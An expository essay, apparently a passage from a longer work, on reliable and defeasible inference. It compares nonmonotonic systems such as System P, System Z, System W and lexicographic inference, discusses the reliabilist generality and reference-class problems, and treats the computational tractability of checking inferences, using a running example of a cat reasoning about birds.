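We could instead call an inference trivial if its conclusion follows by logic alone. That covers "a bird or a fish", but also every proof in mathematics. In *Reliable deduction*, Rosa (2017) points out that people discover things by deduction all the time. A detective works out from the evidence that the butler did it, and a mathematician derives a surprising theorem from obvious axioms. Deduction can even produce knowledge from no premises. For example, someone can suppose that Judy is a feminist philosopher, infer under that supposition that some feminists are philosophers, and so come to know that if Judy is a feminist philosopher,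 some feminists are philosophers.

Standard epistemic logic, the formal theory of knowledge, does not allow for such discoveries. In this theory, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every case compatible with the agent's evidence. Anything that follows from the agent's knowledge is also true in all those cases, so the agent already knows it, along with every theorem of mathematics. Rosa treats the theory as an idealization that is useful for some purposes but cannot represent what a person gains from a proof. But it does show that deduction can never rule out a case that the premises left open.

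When the cat sees a bird, no deduction from "it is a bird" can help the cat decide where to jump, because a bird may fly off or may be unable to fly.

An inference is best called trivial when its conclusion gives the agent no information it can use. A proof can then be useful to a mathematician who had not seen that the theorem followed, but trivial for an imaginary agent that sees all consequences at once. However, usefulness varies between agents and is hard to define formally. Logicians usually compare systems of rules by their conclusions instead, and call one system stronger than another if it yields all the same conclusions and some more. This is only a rough guide to usefulness, because a system could yield thousands of extra conclusions that no agent would ever need.

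### What truth preservation leaves out

Rosa also asks what makes deduction reliable. The answer has to concern types of inference, because a single step can be valid by luck. For example, someone might infer that the Second World War ended in 1945 from the belief that it began in 1939 and ended in 1945. This inference is valid, but it belongs to a bad type, because the person would have drawn the same conclusion from any belief implying that the war lasted more than five years.

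Rosa accepts that a type of deduction is reliable if the premises logically entail the conclusion in every instance, but thinks that requiring this would leave out many reliable deductions. For example, if f(2) is greater than f(4) and f(4) is greater than f(8), then f(2) is greater than f(8). This follows from the meaning of "greater than", not from the argument's logical form, since an argument with the same form fails for "next to". We could add a premise that "greater than" is transitive, but people can make the inference without holding that general belief.

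He prefers to explain reliability by a broader kind of entailment, in which the nature of the things concerned makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. The cat's inference from "bird" to "flies" still fails, because a flightless bird would be possible even if every bird the cat ever met could fly.

The two kinds of inference also differ in what an agent can keep believing when the conclusion turns out to be false. A person who infers that Ana and Mosi were born in the same city, because both were born in Durban, must give up one of those two beliefs about Durban if they learn that the cities were different. A cat that infers that a bird can fly can still believe it is a bird after finding that it can't.

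Someone who insisted on truth preservation could try to write the exceptions into the premise, as in "if it is a bird and is not a penguin, an ostrich, a chick or injured, then it flies." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* considers this strategy for laws of nature and objects that the statements become extremely cumbersome and that there are exceptions nobody has met or could imagine. An agent that used such statements would also have to check every condition before drawing the conclusion, and by then it might be too late to act on it.

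### Red birds and System P

Definitions that allow exceptions can still be too strong for judging inferences from one default conditional to another. System P, for example, rejects the inference from "birds normally fly" to "red birds normally fly" because it strengthens the antecedent, even though the added condition seems harmless.

For any probability r below 1, we can construct a case that blocks the step. Let a share 1 − r of all birds be red and unable to fly, and let the remaining birds be some other colour and able to fly. Then

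P(flies | bird) = r, but P(flies | red bird) = 0.

With r = 0.99, this is a flock of 1,000 in which the only ten red birds are the only ten that cannot fly.

*Weak Nonmonotonic Probabilistic Logics* (Lukasiewicz, 2002) gives the example of an agent that knows that all eagles are birds and that birds fly with a probability of at least 0.95. From this it follows only that eagles fly with a probability between 0 and 1.

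This is a serious weakness, because every bird an agent meets has other properties besides being a bird. The one in front of the cat is red, small, and sitting on a particular fence. System P lets us add a condition only if it is normal for birds, and a detailed description of any individual nearly always includes something unusual. If the cat uses everything it has noticed, it can't infer from "birds normally fly" that this bird flies. It could ignore the extra details, but then it would also have to ignore the fact that a bird is a penguin.

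### How System Z works

System Z, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1990, deals with this by assuming that everything is as normal as the accepted defaults allow. It ranks the possible cases, with rank 0 for the most normal. Rankings also show why System P is so cautious. Thorn, Eichhorn and colleagues explain in *Qualitative Probabilistic Inference with Default Inheritance* that System P yields a default only if that default holds in every ranking that fits the accepted defaults. Some of those rankings treat red birds as abnormal. System Z uses a single ranking, which gives each case the lowest rank it can have.

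A case violates a default if the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. A set of defaults tolerates a given default if there is a possible case in which both of its parts are true and which violates nothing in the set. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the defaults that the whole set tolerates. They form layer 0.
2. Set them aside and test the remaining defaults against one another. Those that pass form layer 1. Repeat until no defaults are left.
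3. Give rank 0 to every case that violates nothing. Give any other case a rank one higher than the highest layer in which it violates a default.
4. Accept "if A, then normally B" if the lowest rank among the cases with A and B is lower than the lowest rank among the cases with A but not B.

The set of defaults "birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly" tolerates "birds fly", because a flying bird that is not a penguin violates none of them. It does not tolerate "penguins are birds", because a penguin that is a bird violates "penguins do not fly" if it flies and "birds fly" if it doesn't. It also does not tolerate "penguins do not fly", because a flightless penguin violates "birds fly" if it is a bird and "penguins are birds" if it isn't.

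So "birds fly" is alone in layer 0. Once we set it aside, a flightless penguin that is a bird satisfies both of the other defaults, which therefore form layer 1. The ranks are as follows:

| Case | Violated defaults | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Bird, not a penguin, flies | None | 0 |
| Neither a bird nor a penguin | None | 0 |
| Bird, not a penguin, does not fly | Birds fly | 1 |
| Penguin and bird, does not fly | Birds fly | 1 |
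| Penguin and bird, flies | Penguins do not fly | 2 |
| Penguin but not a bird, does not fly | Penguins are birds | 2 |
| Penguin but not a bird, flies | Penguins are birds; penguins do not fly | 2 |

For the query "penguin", the most normal flightless case has rank 1 and the most normal flying case has rank 2, so System Z yields "penguins normally do not fly". The tolerance test automatically gives the default about penguins priority over "birds fly", because every penguin that satisfies the default about penguins is an exception to "birds fly".

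For the query "red bird", we divide each case into a red one and one of another colour. No default mentions colour, so the ranks stay the same. A red bird that flies has rank 0 and a red bird that doesn't has rank 1, so System Z yields "red birds normally fly".

The rule behind this is rational monotony, which lets us infer "if A and C, then normally B" from "if A, then normally B" unless the defaults yield "if A, then normally not C". System Z follows this rule, whereas System P lets us add C only if the defaults yield "if A, then normally C".

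People seem to reason this way too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that we presume a factor to be causally irrelevant unless we know otherwise, because we constantly meet new combinations of factors and cannot check them all in advance. Being unable to check them all gives an agent a good reason to make the presumption, but it isn't evidence that the presumption is true.

### Penguins and their wings

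System Z still misses some inferences that most people would make. Suppose we add "birds have wings" to the three defaults. This default joins "birds fly" in layer 0, because an ordinary flying bird with wings violates none of the defaults. We then ask whether penguins have wings.

A flightless penguin with wings violates "birds fly" and has rank 1. A flightless penguin without wings violates both "birds fly" and "birds have wings", but these rules are both in layer 0, so its rank is also 1. Because the ranks are equal, System Z yields no conclusion about whether penguins have wings.

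This is the drowning problem. A rank records only the highest layer in which a case violates a default. Once a penguin has violated one default in layer 0, also violating the default about wings, which is in the same layer, makes no difference to its rank, so the wings default "drowns".

According to Thorn and colleagues, it is controversial whether an exceptional subclass should inherit the other typical features of its class. A cautious reasoner might say that penguins are already strange birds, so we shouldn't assume they are normal in other ways.

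That defence looks much weaker when the second default has nothing to do with birds. *Inference with System W Satisfies Syntax Splitting* (Haldimann and Beierle, 2022) gives an example in which the agent also accepts that dark objects are normally not visible at night. System Z lets the agent infer that a dark object is not visible, but not that a dark penguin is not visible. Any dark penguin already violates a default in layer 0, so being visible as well doesn't raise its rank. A penguin's inability to fly therefore blocks an unrelated inference about whether it is visible.

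Haldimann and Beierle use two conditions, from earlier work by Kern-Isberner, Beierle and Brewka, to rule out such results. Both apply when the defaults divide into groups that share no vocabulary, such as one about birds and one about darkness:

- Relevance: conclusions in the vocabulary of one group depend only on the defaults in that group.
- Independence: adding information in the vocabulary of another group never changes those conclusions, provided that the information is consistent.

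The dark penguin violates independence, and it does so in System P as well as in System Z.

Thorn and colleagues also argue that exceptional subclasses should inherit because nearly every subclass is exceptional in some respect. If a group makes up only a small part of all birds, birds are normally not members of it, and an agent may well know this. Suppose the agent learns, correctly, that birds are normally not red. Every red bird now violates a default in layer 0, so a red bird has rank 1 whether or not it flies. System Z therefore no longer yields "red birds normally fly", even though the rarity of red birds is no reason to doubt that they fly. This seems decisive against System Z's way of handling exceptions, because rare features are what make individual birds recognizable.

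### Three ways to repair System Z

The repairs all keep more information about which defaults a case violates.

Lexicographic inference compares two cases by counting how many defaults each violates in the highest layer. The case with fewer violations is more normal. If the numbers are equal, we compare the next layer down. Both kinds of flightless penguin violate nothing in layer 1. In layer 0, the one with wings violates one default and the one without wings violates two, so penguins normally have wings. *Towards Non-Monotonic Entailment in Propositional Defeasible Standpoint Logic* (2026) finds the drowning problem in a logic for reasoning about different points of view, using an example with two separate laws of physics instead of flying and wings. It shows that lexicographic inference avoids the problem there too.

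A c-representation gives each default a penalty, and the rank of a case is the sum of the penalties for the defaults it violates. The penalties must be large enough that the resulting ranking accepts every original default. In the penguin example, the smallest suitable penalties are 1 for "birds fly", 1 for "birds have wings", and 2 for each default about penguins. A flightless penguin then has rank 1 with wings and rank 1 + 1 = 2 without them, so again penguins normally have wings.

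Other penalties would also work, and different choices of penalties can lead to different conclusions. Skeptical c-inference accepts only the conclusions that follow on every suitable choice. Thorn and colleagues instead define MinC, which selects one choice by making the ranks as small as possible.

*Nonmonotonic Inferences with Qualitative Conditionals based on Preferred Structures on Worlds* (Komo and Beierle, 2020) introduces System W, which compares cases by which defaults they violate, without using counts or penalties. One case is more normal than another if, in the highest layer where they violate different defaults, the second violates every default the first does and at least one more. The system yields "if A, then normally B" if, for every case with A but not B, there is a more normal case with both. The penguin with wings violates only "birds fly", while the one without wings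 also violates "birds have wings", so the system concludes that penguins normally have wings.

The layers are essential to this. Komo and Beierle consider a simpler method that compares violated defaults without them. A flying penguin violates "penguins do not fly", and a flightless one violates "birds fly". Neither set of violated defaults contains the other, so the method cannot even infer that penguins do not fly, a default the agent accepted at the start.

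Komo and Beierle prove that System W satisfies all the rules of System P and yields every inference that System Z and skeptical c-inference yield, plus others. Haldimann and Beierle later proved that it meets the relevance and independence conditions. System W also infers that red birds fly, even if birds are normally not red, because a red bird that flies violates only that default, while one that doesn't fly also violates "birds fly".

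Lexicographic inference is stronger still. If one case violates only some of the defaults that another violates, it also violates fewer, so every conclusion of System W is also a lexicographic conclusion. The reverse is not true. Suppose an agent accepts that birds normally fly, sing and build nests, and then learns that a particular bird either cannot fly or neither sings nor builds nests. Lexicographic inference concludes that the bird cannot fly, because that violates one default rather than two. System W does not draw this conclusion, because neither set of violations contains the other.

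System W's caution seems right here. Suppose ten birds in a flock of 1,000 cannot fly but sing and build nests, while another 50 fly but neither sing nor build nests. All three defaults have a probability of at least 0.95. Of the 60 birds that fit the description, 50 can fly, so the lexicographic conclusion is wrong five times out of six. Counting violations works only if exceptions are about equally rare and do not tend to occur together.

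*Reasoning in Defeasible Description Logics with System W and Lexicographic Inference* (Casini, Haldimann and Meyer, 2025) extends both systems beyond simple "if ... then" statements to description logics, which are formal languages for describing classes and the relations between their members.

### System QC and the penguins that do not exist

System QC treats every default as if it had no exceptions. It replaces "if A, then normally B" with the elementary-logic statement "if A, then B". A new default then follows if its corresponding statement follows by ordinary deduction. We get the same system by adding unrestricted strengthening of the antecedent to System P.

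This makes power easy to get. From "birds normally fly" an agent can conclude that red birds fly, that eagles fly, and that birds with broken wings fly.

QC yields contradictory and arbitrary conclusions when the agent knows about exceptions. Penguins are birds and birds fly, so QC yields "penguins normally fly". It also yields "penguins normally do not fly", which is one of the premises. If the premises have no exceptions, they can all be true only if there are no penguins. Anything is then vacuously true of every penguin, so QC also yields "penguins normally have gills".

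An agent using System Z is better off after learning that penguins don't fly, because it stops expecting them to. In QC, adding premises never removes a conclusion, so an agent that learns the same fact still concludes that penguins fly and also draws an unlimited number of new mistaken conclusions.

QC does no worse than System Z when the defaults do not conflict. Lukasiewicz, who studied versions of these systems that can also use probabilities, proved that System Z and lexicographic inference give the same results as the exceptionless reading whenever all the relevant defaults can consistently be read that way. So System Z in effect treats defaults as exceptionless until that leads to a contradiction. The query "red bird" leads to no contradiction, so "birds fly" applies in full. Because the query "penguin" does lead to one, System Z drops "birds fly", the less specific default.

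### What the extra power assumes

Lukasiewicz also shows that inference gets stronger from System P to System Z, then to lexicographic inference, and finally to the exceptionless reading. An agent using a stronger system can conclude more from the same defaults, but only by assuming more about the world. System P requires no assumptions beyond the premises, while System Z requires the agent to assume that features its defaults don't mention make no difference.

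That assumption may be false. In the flock where every red bird is flightless, an agent using System Z will be wrong about every red bird it meets, and it can't detect the error by reasoning because none of its defaults conflicts with the conclusion. If it then learns that red birds normally do not fly, the new default goes into layer 1 and System Z gives the right answer. How much harm the false assumption does depends on how soon the agent notices its mistakes. A cat that waits for a red bird to take off will find out quickly, but an agent that never checks its conclusions could go on making the same mistake indefinitely.

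System Z also reverses defaults. From "birds normally fly" alone it yields "things that do not fly are normally not birds", because a flightless bird violates the default and a flightless tortoise doesn't. In an aviary with 1,000 birds, ten of them flightless, and five tortoises, the original default has a probability of 0.99. But only five of the 15 flightless animals are not birds, so the reversed default is right a third of the time. The inference is good where flightless birds are rare among flightless things, as they are in most places.

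System W, lexicographic inference and c-representations rely on the further assumption that an exception in one respect does not bring exceptions in others. This holds for penguins' wings, but if we replace "birds have wings" with "birds perch in trees", the same calculation yields "penguins normally perch in trees", which is false because penguins cannot fly. System Z avoids this mistake because it yields no conclusion about perching.

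The two sets of defaults have the same form and differ only in that one says "have wings" where the other says "perch in trees". Any system that uses only the form of the defaults must therefore draw both conclusions or neither. An agent can get both right only by knowing more about birds. If it also accepts "birds that cannot fly normally do not perch in trees", then all of these systems except QC will avoid the conclusion that penguins perch in trees.

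## Reliable in which situations? The choice of reference class

The inference from "bird" to "flies" is right 99 times in 100 in the flock of 1,000, but never in a penguin colony. We therefore can't apply a definition such as "P(B | A) is at least 0.95" until we have decided which inferences count as the same type and in which set of situations, called the reference class, to count them. Depending on the reference class, the definition may admit a risky inference or reject a good one.

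### One inference under three descriptions

Suppose that a cat on a farm sees a duck on the pond, believes that it is a bird and infers that it can fly. This duck can fly, but the farmer has clipped the wings of most of the others. Over its life the cat has drawn many similar inferences from true beliefs, and we can describe the latest one in at least three ways:

| Type of inference | Cases | Right | Success rate |
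|---|---|---|---|
| From an animal's kind to what it can do | 10,000 | 7,000 | 0.70 |
| From "bird" to "can fly" | 2,000 | 1,940 | 0.97 |
| From "bird" to "can fly", about a duck on the farm pond | 50 | 10 | 0.20 |

All three descriptions are true of the same event in the same cat, but with a threshold of 0.95, the inference is reliable only under the middle one.

This is the generality problem, which Goldman anticipated in 1979 and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman later turned into a major objection to reliabilism. In their example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree near his house. We could classify the process as perception, vision, or the visual experience of a maple tree on a sunny afternoon, and each of these types has its own success rate.

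Very narrow types make reliability worthless as a standard. If we count only inferences about this duck on this particular morning, there is one case, and the success rate is 1 because the duck can fly. By the same method, any lucky guess is perfectly reliable. Very broad types fail to separate good inferences from bad ones. The type "from an animal's kind to what it can do" also includes the cat's inference from "dog" to "can climb trees". That inference is nearly always wrong, but it gets the same score as the inference about the duck, 0.70.

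Conee and Feldman set three requirements for a solution. Erik Olsson (2016), in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, reports them as follows:

- It must be principled, so we may not choose types ad hoc.
- It must give defensible verdicts, so the reliability of the chosen types should roughly match how justified the beliefs are.
- It must remain reliabilist, so we may not pick out types with epistemic notions that are foreign to the theory.

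The problem would be easy if the solution didn't have to be principled, because we could decide which inferences we liked and then describe each one in whatever way gave the right result.

### Types fixed by statistics or by evidence

One principled method is to keep dividing a type as long as the divisions change the success rate. James Beebe proposed a version of this in 2004. On the farm, separating out the pond ducks changes the rate from 0.97 to 0.20, so we should do it. But we should then also separate the 40 pond ducks with clipped wings, none of which can fly, from the other ten, all of which can. If we continue, every type ends up with a rate of 0 or 1, and an inference counts as reliable whenever its conclusion is true. According to the encyclopedia, Dutant and Olsson raised this objection in 2013, adding that if the method avoids this result, it may fail to select a single type.

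Jack Lyons avoids much of the trouble by counting only differences that affect the agent's mental processing, such as the lighting or where the agent directs its attention. If the cat has not noticed that the bird's wing is clipped, the clipped wing does not affect the cat's thinking, so it cannot define a type.

In Comesaña's simpler solution, the relevant type always has the form "believing that p based on evidence e". Conditional probability already works like this, since P(B | A) involves only a premise and a conclusion. If the cat relied only on the belief that the duck was a bird, its inference has a rate of 0.97, but if it relied on the belief that this was a duck on the farm pond, the rate is 0.20.

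This solution is principled. The encyclopedia reports Comesaña's argument that every theory of justified belief has to say what a belief is based on. This includes evidentialism, Conee and Feldman's own view that a belief is justified if it fits the person's evidence. The solution is less clearly reliabilist, because Goldman wanted to explain justification without mentioning evidence. But Comesaña needs only the mental states from which the agent formed the belief, and reliability determines whether they are good evidence, which seems close enough to Goldman's aim.

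The verdicts are harder to defend when a conclusion could not have been false. If someone infers that 17 × 23 = 391 because it is Tuesday, the inference is absurd, but its type, believing that conclusion on that evidence, has a perfect success rate.

Jeffrey Tolly's 2021 answer helps with such cases. Like Comesaña, he starts from the exact pair of evidence and conclusion, but he requires reliability across several types of inference around that pair, some broader than others. Similarity to that pair determines which other types count. The broader types around the Tuesday inference would presumably include inferring other products from the day of the week, and almost all of those inferences would be wrong.

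Tolly's requirement could also exclude good inferences. The cat's inference passes as a step from "bird" to "can fly", with a reliability of 0.97, but fails as a step from an animal's kind to what it can do, with a reliability of 0.70. To avoid excluding it, we need a measure of similarity under which the broader type is too different to count. Tolly's solution is still reliabilist and gives better verdicts than Comesaña's, but it is only as principled as that measure.

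### Types fixed by ordinary categories

Olsson takes his solution from the psychology of classification. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found that people strongly prefer categories of middling breadth, such as "chair" rather than "furniture" or "kitchen chair". In one of Rosch's studies, at least 530 of 540 answers used the same middle-level word for an object. Rosch's explanation is that people want categories broad enough to be economical but narrow enough to be informative. We can infer very little about an object from the word "furniture", and "kitchen chair" adds little to what we can infer from "chair".

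Olsson expects people to agree on how to classify ways of forming beliefs. If Wilma is looking at a tree in daylight, most people will say that she sees it, rather than that she perceives it or sees it clearly in good light. Seeing is then the relevant type, and it is reliable for everyday purposes.

Goldman objected in correspondence that reliability can switch back and forth as categories get narrower. Suppose that John sees Susan, but something partly blocks his view. Seeing is reliable, seeing with a partly blocked view is not, and seeing with a partly blocked view that leaves the face visible is reliable again. Olsson therefore amended his rule to choose the broadest category that gets the same verdict as the narrowest one under consideration. John's process then counts as seeing if Susan's face is visible, and as seeing with a partly blocked view if it is hidden.

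Under the amended rule, the narrowest category determines the verdict, and the broader one only supplies a name for it. On the farm, the narrowest category in the table is unreliable, so the cat's inference is too. But if somebody points out that this duck's wings are intact, an even narrower category applies and the inference becomes reliable. Olsson replies that people soon stop proposing finer categories. That is probably true, but the reliability of an inference would then depend on when a conversation about it ended.

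Martin Jönsson found experimental support for Olsson's claim about ordinary judgment. Olsson reads Conee and Feldman as predicting that people will agree about whether a belief is justified but not about whether its source is reliable, unless someone names a type of process for them. Jönsson tested this prediction by showing people film clips in which characters reached conclusions. The viewers largely agreed on how the characters had formed their beliefs, and for some clips they all agreed. The more reliable they thought a process was, the more justified they thought the belief.

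These results suggest that the verdicts are defensible in that they fit what people think. They do not show that people choose the right types, and Olsson accepts that his account is descriptive and gives no method for finding the correct one. Ordinary categories also seem to suit perception better than inference. "She worked it out" covers both good and bad reasoning, so a type that broad would again give both the same score. It is better to base a definition of reliable inference on the evidence, as Comesaña and Tolly do.

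Goldman later questioned whether we need a single correct type. In his example, Geraldine sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots using roughly the same technique each time. Her friend Henry can see that the technique is reliable without being able to specify it. This reply works when every sensible description gives a similar success rate. Olsson likewise notes that finding a set of types that are all reliable or all unreliable would be enough. The cat's inference is difficult because sensible descriptions of it give different success rates.

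### Choosing the situations

After settling the type of inference, we still have to choose the reference class. The cat relied on "bird" at the pond and elsewhere, so all 2,000 inferences belong to one type. Away from the pond, the cat was right in 1,930 of 1,950 cases, or 99% of the time. A cat that never left the pond would be right only 20% of the time with the same inference.

Alston, in *Goldman on Epistemic Justification*, rejects the most obvious reference class, everything that has actually happened, because a process can be reliable even if nobody ever uses it, and an unreliable instrument used only once may give a correct reading by chance. Comesaña agrees and therefore also considers situations that could have occurred. He thinks very unusual ones should not count, but finds it hard to say which ones are unusual. He suggests counting situations that are highly probable given the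 actual one, or defining reliability directly as an objective conditional probability. The probability must be objective because an agent does not become reliable by having crazy opinions about probabilities.

An inference's success rate also depends on which years we include. Matthew Frise observed in 2018 that weather forecasts were more reliable than they had been twenty years earlier, so inferring "it will rain" from "rain is forecast" has a higher success rate if we include only the more recent years.

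### The deceived thinker and normal worlds

The choice of situations matters most for the victims of the deceiving demon, whose beliefs seem justified although their perception is unreliable. Lyons's reply that their inferences are conditionally reliable works well for deduction, which preserves truth in any world. It is less convincing for an inference such as "bird, so flies". If the demon's world contains no birds, the inference never starts from a true belief, so its success rate is undefined. If the demon allows real birds but breaks their wings, the rate is zero, even though the victims reason exactly as we do.

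In his 1986 book *Epistemology and Cognition*, Goldman proposed measuring reliability in "normal worlds". These are the possible worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one, such as our beliefs about what sorts of objects and events it contains. Rules for forming beliefs are right in any world, including the demon's, if they lead to a high enough proportion of true beliefs in normal worlds. On this view, the demon's victims are justified because their ways of forming beliefs are reliable in normal worlds.

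Alston's counterexample is a world where people form beliefs from spontaneous fantasies and an indulgent God makes most of those beliefs true. This way of forming beliefs is highly reliable there but not in normal worlds, so on Goldman's proposal these people are unjustified. Alston calls this chauvinism. If our general beliefs about the world are badly mistaken, our own world is not normal in Goldman's sense, and an inference could count as reliable while failing every time anyone used it. For correctness, this objection is even more serious than Alston's.

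In 1988, Goldman stopped measuring reliability in normal worlds. He measured it instead in worlds close to the believer's own, and called the demon's victims justified only in a weaker sense. Alston thought this was on the right track and suggested counting the kinds of circumstances that people typically encounter.

Comesaña offered another solution in 2002. When we call the victim's belief justified, we may mean that the process behind it is reliable in our world, which is true, or that it is reliable in the victim's world, which is false. This solution is attractive for inference because we can say where an inference is reliable instead of just calling it reliable.

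### Reliability relative to an environment

Some recent reliabilists have returned to normality. They ask whether a process would work in conditions that are normal for using it, and no longer define normality by our beliefs about the world. Dusi (2024), in *Reliabilist epistemology meets bounded rationality*, tests this idea on Temp, who reads the temperature from a broken thermometer. Unknown to him, a guardian angel keeps adjusting the room to match the reading. Temp's beliefs are always true, but they don't seem rational. The test counts his process as unreliable, because normal conditions don't include a guardian angel, and without one he would usually be wrong. It counts the perception of the demon's victim as reliable, because that perception would work well in normal conditions.

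Dusi accepts the test but thinks it insufficient, because a method can succeed in one perfectly normal environment and fail in another. His main example is a simple rule of thumb that does well only where its structure suits the information available. Farm ponds are normal too, and no angel or demon needs to interfere for the cat's inference to fail there. Dusi therefore defines rationality relative to an environment:

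A reasoning process is rational in environment E if and only if, under normal conditions, it usually leads to true beliefs in E.

An environment in this sense includes features of both the situation and the agent's mind. Dusi lists the degree of uncertainty, the number of alternatives and the size of the sample the agent has learned from, and says the list is incomplete.

On this definition, the cat's inference is reliable on most of the farm and unreliable at the pond. That is more useful than an overall rate of 0.97, which doesn't show that the cat is usually wrong at the pond. But the pond, the farm and the surrounding county are all environments, and Dusi does not specify how finely we should divide them. If the definition lets us keep dividing them, we will eventually reach an environment with a single duck, and the generality problem returns. The best choice is probably the range of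 situations in which the agent will go on using the inference, since that is where it will make its mistakes.

### Reliability as average accuracy

Most reliabilists discuss beliefs that an agent either has or lacks. Bob Beddor, in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, extends reliability to degrees of confidence. He scores a degree of confidence by how close it is to the truth, then averages the scores over all relevantly similar situations. One of the measures he uses is

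accuracy = 1 − (truth − confidence)²,

where truth is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

Suppose one person is 90% confident of rain and another is 20% confident. If it rains in half of the relevantly similar situations, their average scores are 0.59 and 0.66, so the second person is more reliable. If it rains in three quarters of them, the scores are 0.79 and 0.51, so the first person is more reliable.

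Beddor does not settle whether the relevant situations are those near the actual one or those that are normal for the agent's way of forming beliefs. As a refinement, he suggests including every possible situation but giving more weight to the nearer or more normal ones, which removes the need for a sharp boundary. But he shows that the most reliable degrees of confidence to have before any evidence are then the weights. Choosing the weights therefore determines what an ideal agent would initially believe.

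Beddor suggests setting the threshold at the highest score the agent can achieve on the topic. Alston had also opposed a single standard for everything, because we expect less accuracy from memories of early childhood than from seeing what is in front of us. He would still keep an absolute minimum, and a definition of reliable inference needs one. Otherwise an inference that usually fails could count as reliable just because the agent was incapable of a better one.

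Beddor's most useful result for the generality problem is about agents who learn only truths, can tell what they have learned, and must respond in the same way whenever they have the same evidence. Their most reliable response is to match their confidence in a conclusion to the proportion of relevantly similar situations where it is true, counting only situations that fit the evidence.

If all 2,000 cases on the farm count equally, a cat that cannot recognize the pond should always be 97% confident that a bird can fly, which gives it an average score of 0.971. A cat that recognizes the pond should be 20% confident there and 99% confident elsewhere, which raises its score to 0.986. It would lose this advantage if it noticed the pond but relied only on "bird". Comesaña's method would still give that inference a rate of 0.97, because it considers only the evidence the cat uses. Neither cat has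 to account for clipped wings it cannot see.

The scores still depend on the reference class. Over the 50 pond cases alone, a cat that is always 97% confident averages only 0.25.

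## Tractability: can reliable inferences be generated in time?

A definition of reliability can be correct and powerful but useless in practice if reliable inferences take too long to find. A cat that knew the success rate of every inference in every setting would still go hungry if it took an hour to work out which one to use. Or suppose we counted an inference as reliable whenever its conclusion follows from its premises in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". These inferences never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and they include nearly every proof in mathematics. But as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936, no procedure can determine in every case whether a conclusion follows. An agent that searches systematically for a proof will eventually find one if it exists, but may otherwise search forever.

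### Generating, checking and testing

An agent may need to generate a conclusion, check one that somebody has proposed, or find out whether its method of inference is reliable. These tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

D'Agostino (2013), in *Depth-Bounded Logic for Realistic Agents*, gives the example of an expert-level sudoku, where the full grid follows from the starting digits by simple logic. If a solver could instantly check whether a given digit in a given cell followed from the starting digits, 729 checks would be enough to fill the grid, one for each of the nine digits in each of the 81 cells. So an agent that can check quickly can also generate quickly, provided that there are few candidates. This holds for a cat that only has to choose between "it will fly off" and "it will stay", but not for a mathematician looking for an interesting theorem, because there are infinitely many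 candidates and nearly all of them are dull.

To find out whether a method is reliable, an agent needs a record of how often the method's conclusions were true, and logic alone can't provide one. Reliabilists don't require a reasoner such as a cat to keep this record, but anyone choosing between methods needs it, and learning theory studies how much data and computation it takes to get it. Most of the formal results on the speed of inference are about checking inferences.

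### Truth tables and the worst case

Propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then", has a procedure for checking any conclusion. We list every way the atomic sentences, those with no smaller sentences as parts, can be true or false. Each combination is a row in a truth table. The conclusion follows if it is true in every row where all the premises are true.

Each extra atomic sentence doubles the number of rows of a truth table. Twenty sentences give about a million rows, which a computer that checks a billion rows a second can check in about a thousandth of a second. Sixty sentences give 2⁶⁰ rows, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, which would take the same computer about 36 years. A computer twice as fast could handle only one more sentence in that time.

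The worst-case complexity of a method is the longest time it takes on any problem of size n. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the worst-case time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n². The truth table method does not run in polynomial time because 2ⁿ eventually exceeds every fixed power of n.

We don't always have to write out the whole table. A single row in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false proves that the conclusion does not follow, and we can check it quickly. But to prove that a conclusion does follow, we have to rule out every such row, and nobody knows a way to do this that is always short.

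Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that this problem is what we now call co-NP-complete. Co-NP is the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a proof that we can check quickly, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. A polynomial-time method for any of them would give us one for all the others. Most experts believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

If they are right, every method that always gives the correct answer is slow on some problems, though not necessarily on most. In 1992 David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque tested a standard method on random problems in which each constraint involved three atomic sentences. Problems with few constraints were easy because many rows satisfied them all, and those with very many were easy because contradictions soon appeared. The hard problems clustered around 4.3 constraints per atomic sentence. An agent's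 real problems are not random, so we can't tell from this how often it will meet a hard one.

Defining reliable inference by a less powerful logic, one that licenses fewer inferences, often doesn't make it more tractable. Intuitionistic logic, which rejects the principle that every statement is either true or false, is weaker than classical logic, yet D'Agostino reports that checking its inferences is probably even harder. Several relevance logics, which accept an inference only if the premises bear on the conclusion, have no general procedure for checking inferences.

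### Rules that work in a chain

Checking is much faster if all the premises are simple facts or rules of the form "if A and B, then C", which logicians call Horn rules. William Dowling and Jean Gallier showed in 1984 that a computer can process them in linear time, so doubling the length of the premises roughly doubles the work.

One such method keeps a count of the unestablished conditions for each rule. Whenever the agent learns a fact, it subtracts one from the count of every rule that has this fact as a condition. When a count reaches zero, the agent adds the rule's conclusion to its facts and continues. With 1,000 rules of three conditions each, the agent makes at most 3,000 subtractions, even if the rules mention far more than 60 atomic sentences.

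The method works because the agent never has to guess. But a rule such as "if it has webbed feet, it is a duck or a swan" may require the agent to consider each possibility separately. With 20 such independent rules, it could face about a million combinations.

### Systems P and Z

Default conditionals allow exceptions, but reasoning with them in System P, which accepts only what holds in every suitable ranking of the cases, is no harder than reasoning in propositional logic. Lehmann and Magidor proved in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* that checking whether one default follows from others is co-NP-complete, just like checking a propositional inference.

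Their proof shows that whenever a default does not follow, there is a short counterexample. Suppose that an agent accepts "birds normally fly" and asks whether red birds normally fly. The counterexample consists of two cases, in order of normality:

1. A bird that is not red and flies.
2. A red bird that does not fly.

The accepted default that birds fly holds because the bird flies in the most normal case with a bird, but the proposed default that red birds fly fails because the bird does not fly in the most normal case with a red bird. If an agent accepts n defaults, a counterexample never needs more than n + 1 cases, because each case except the last accounts for at least one default that the earlier cases didn't.

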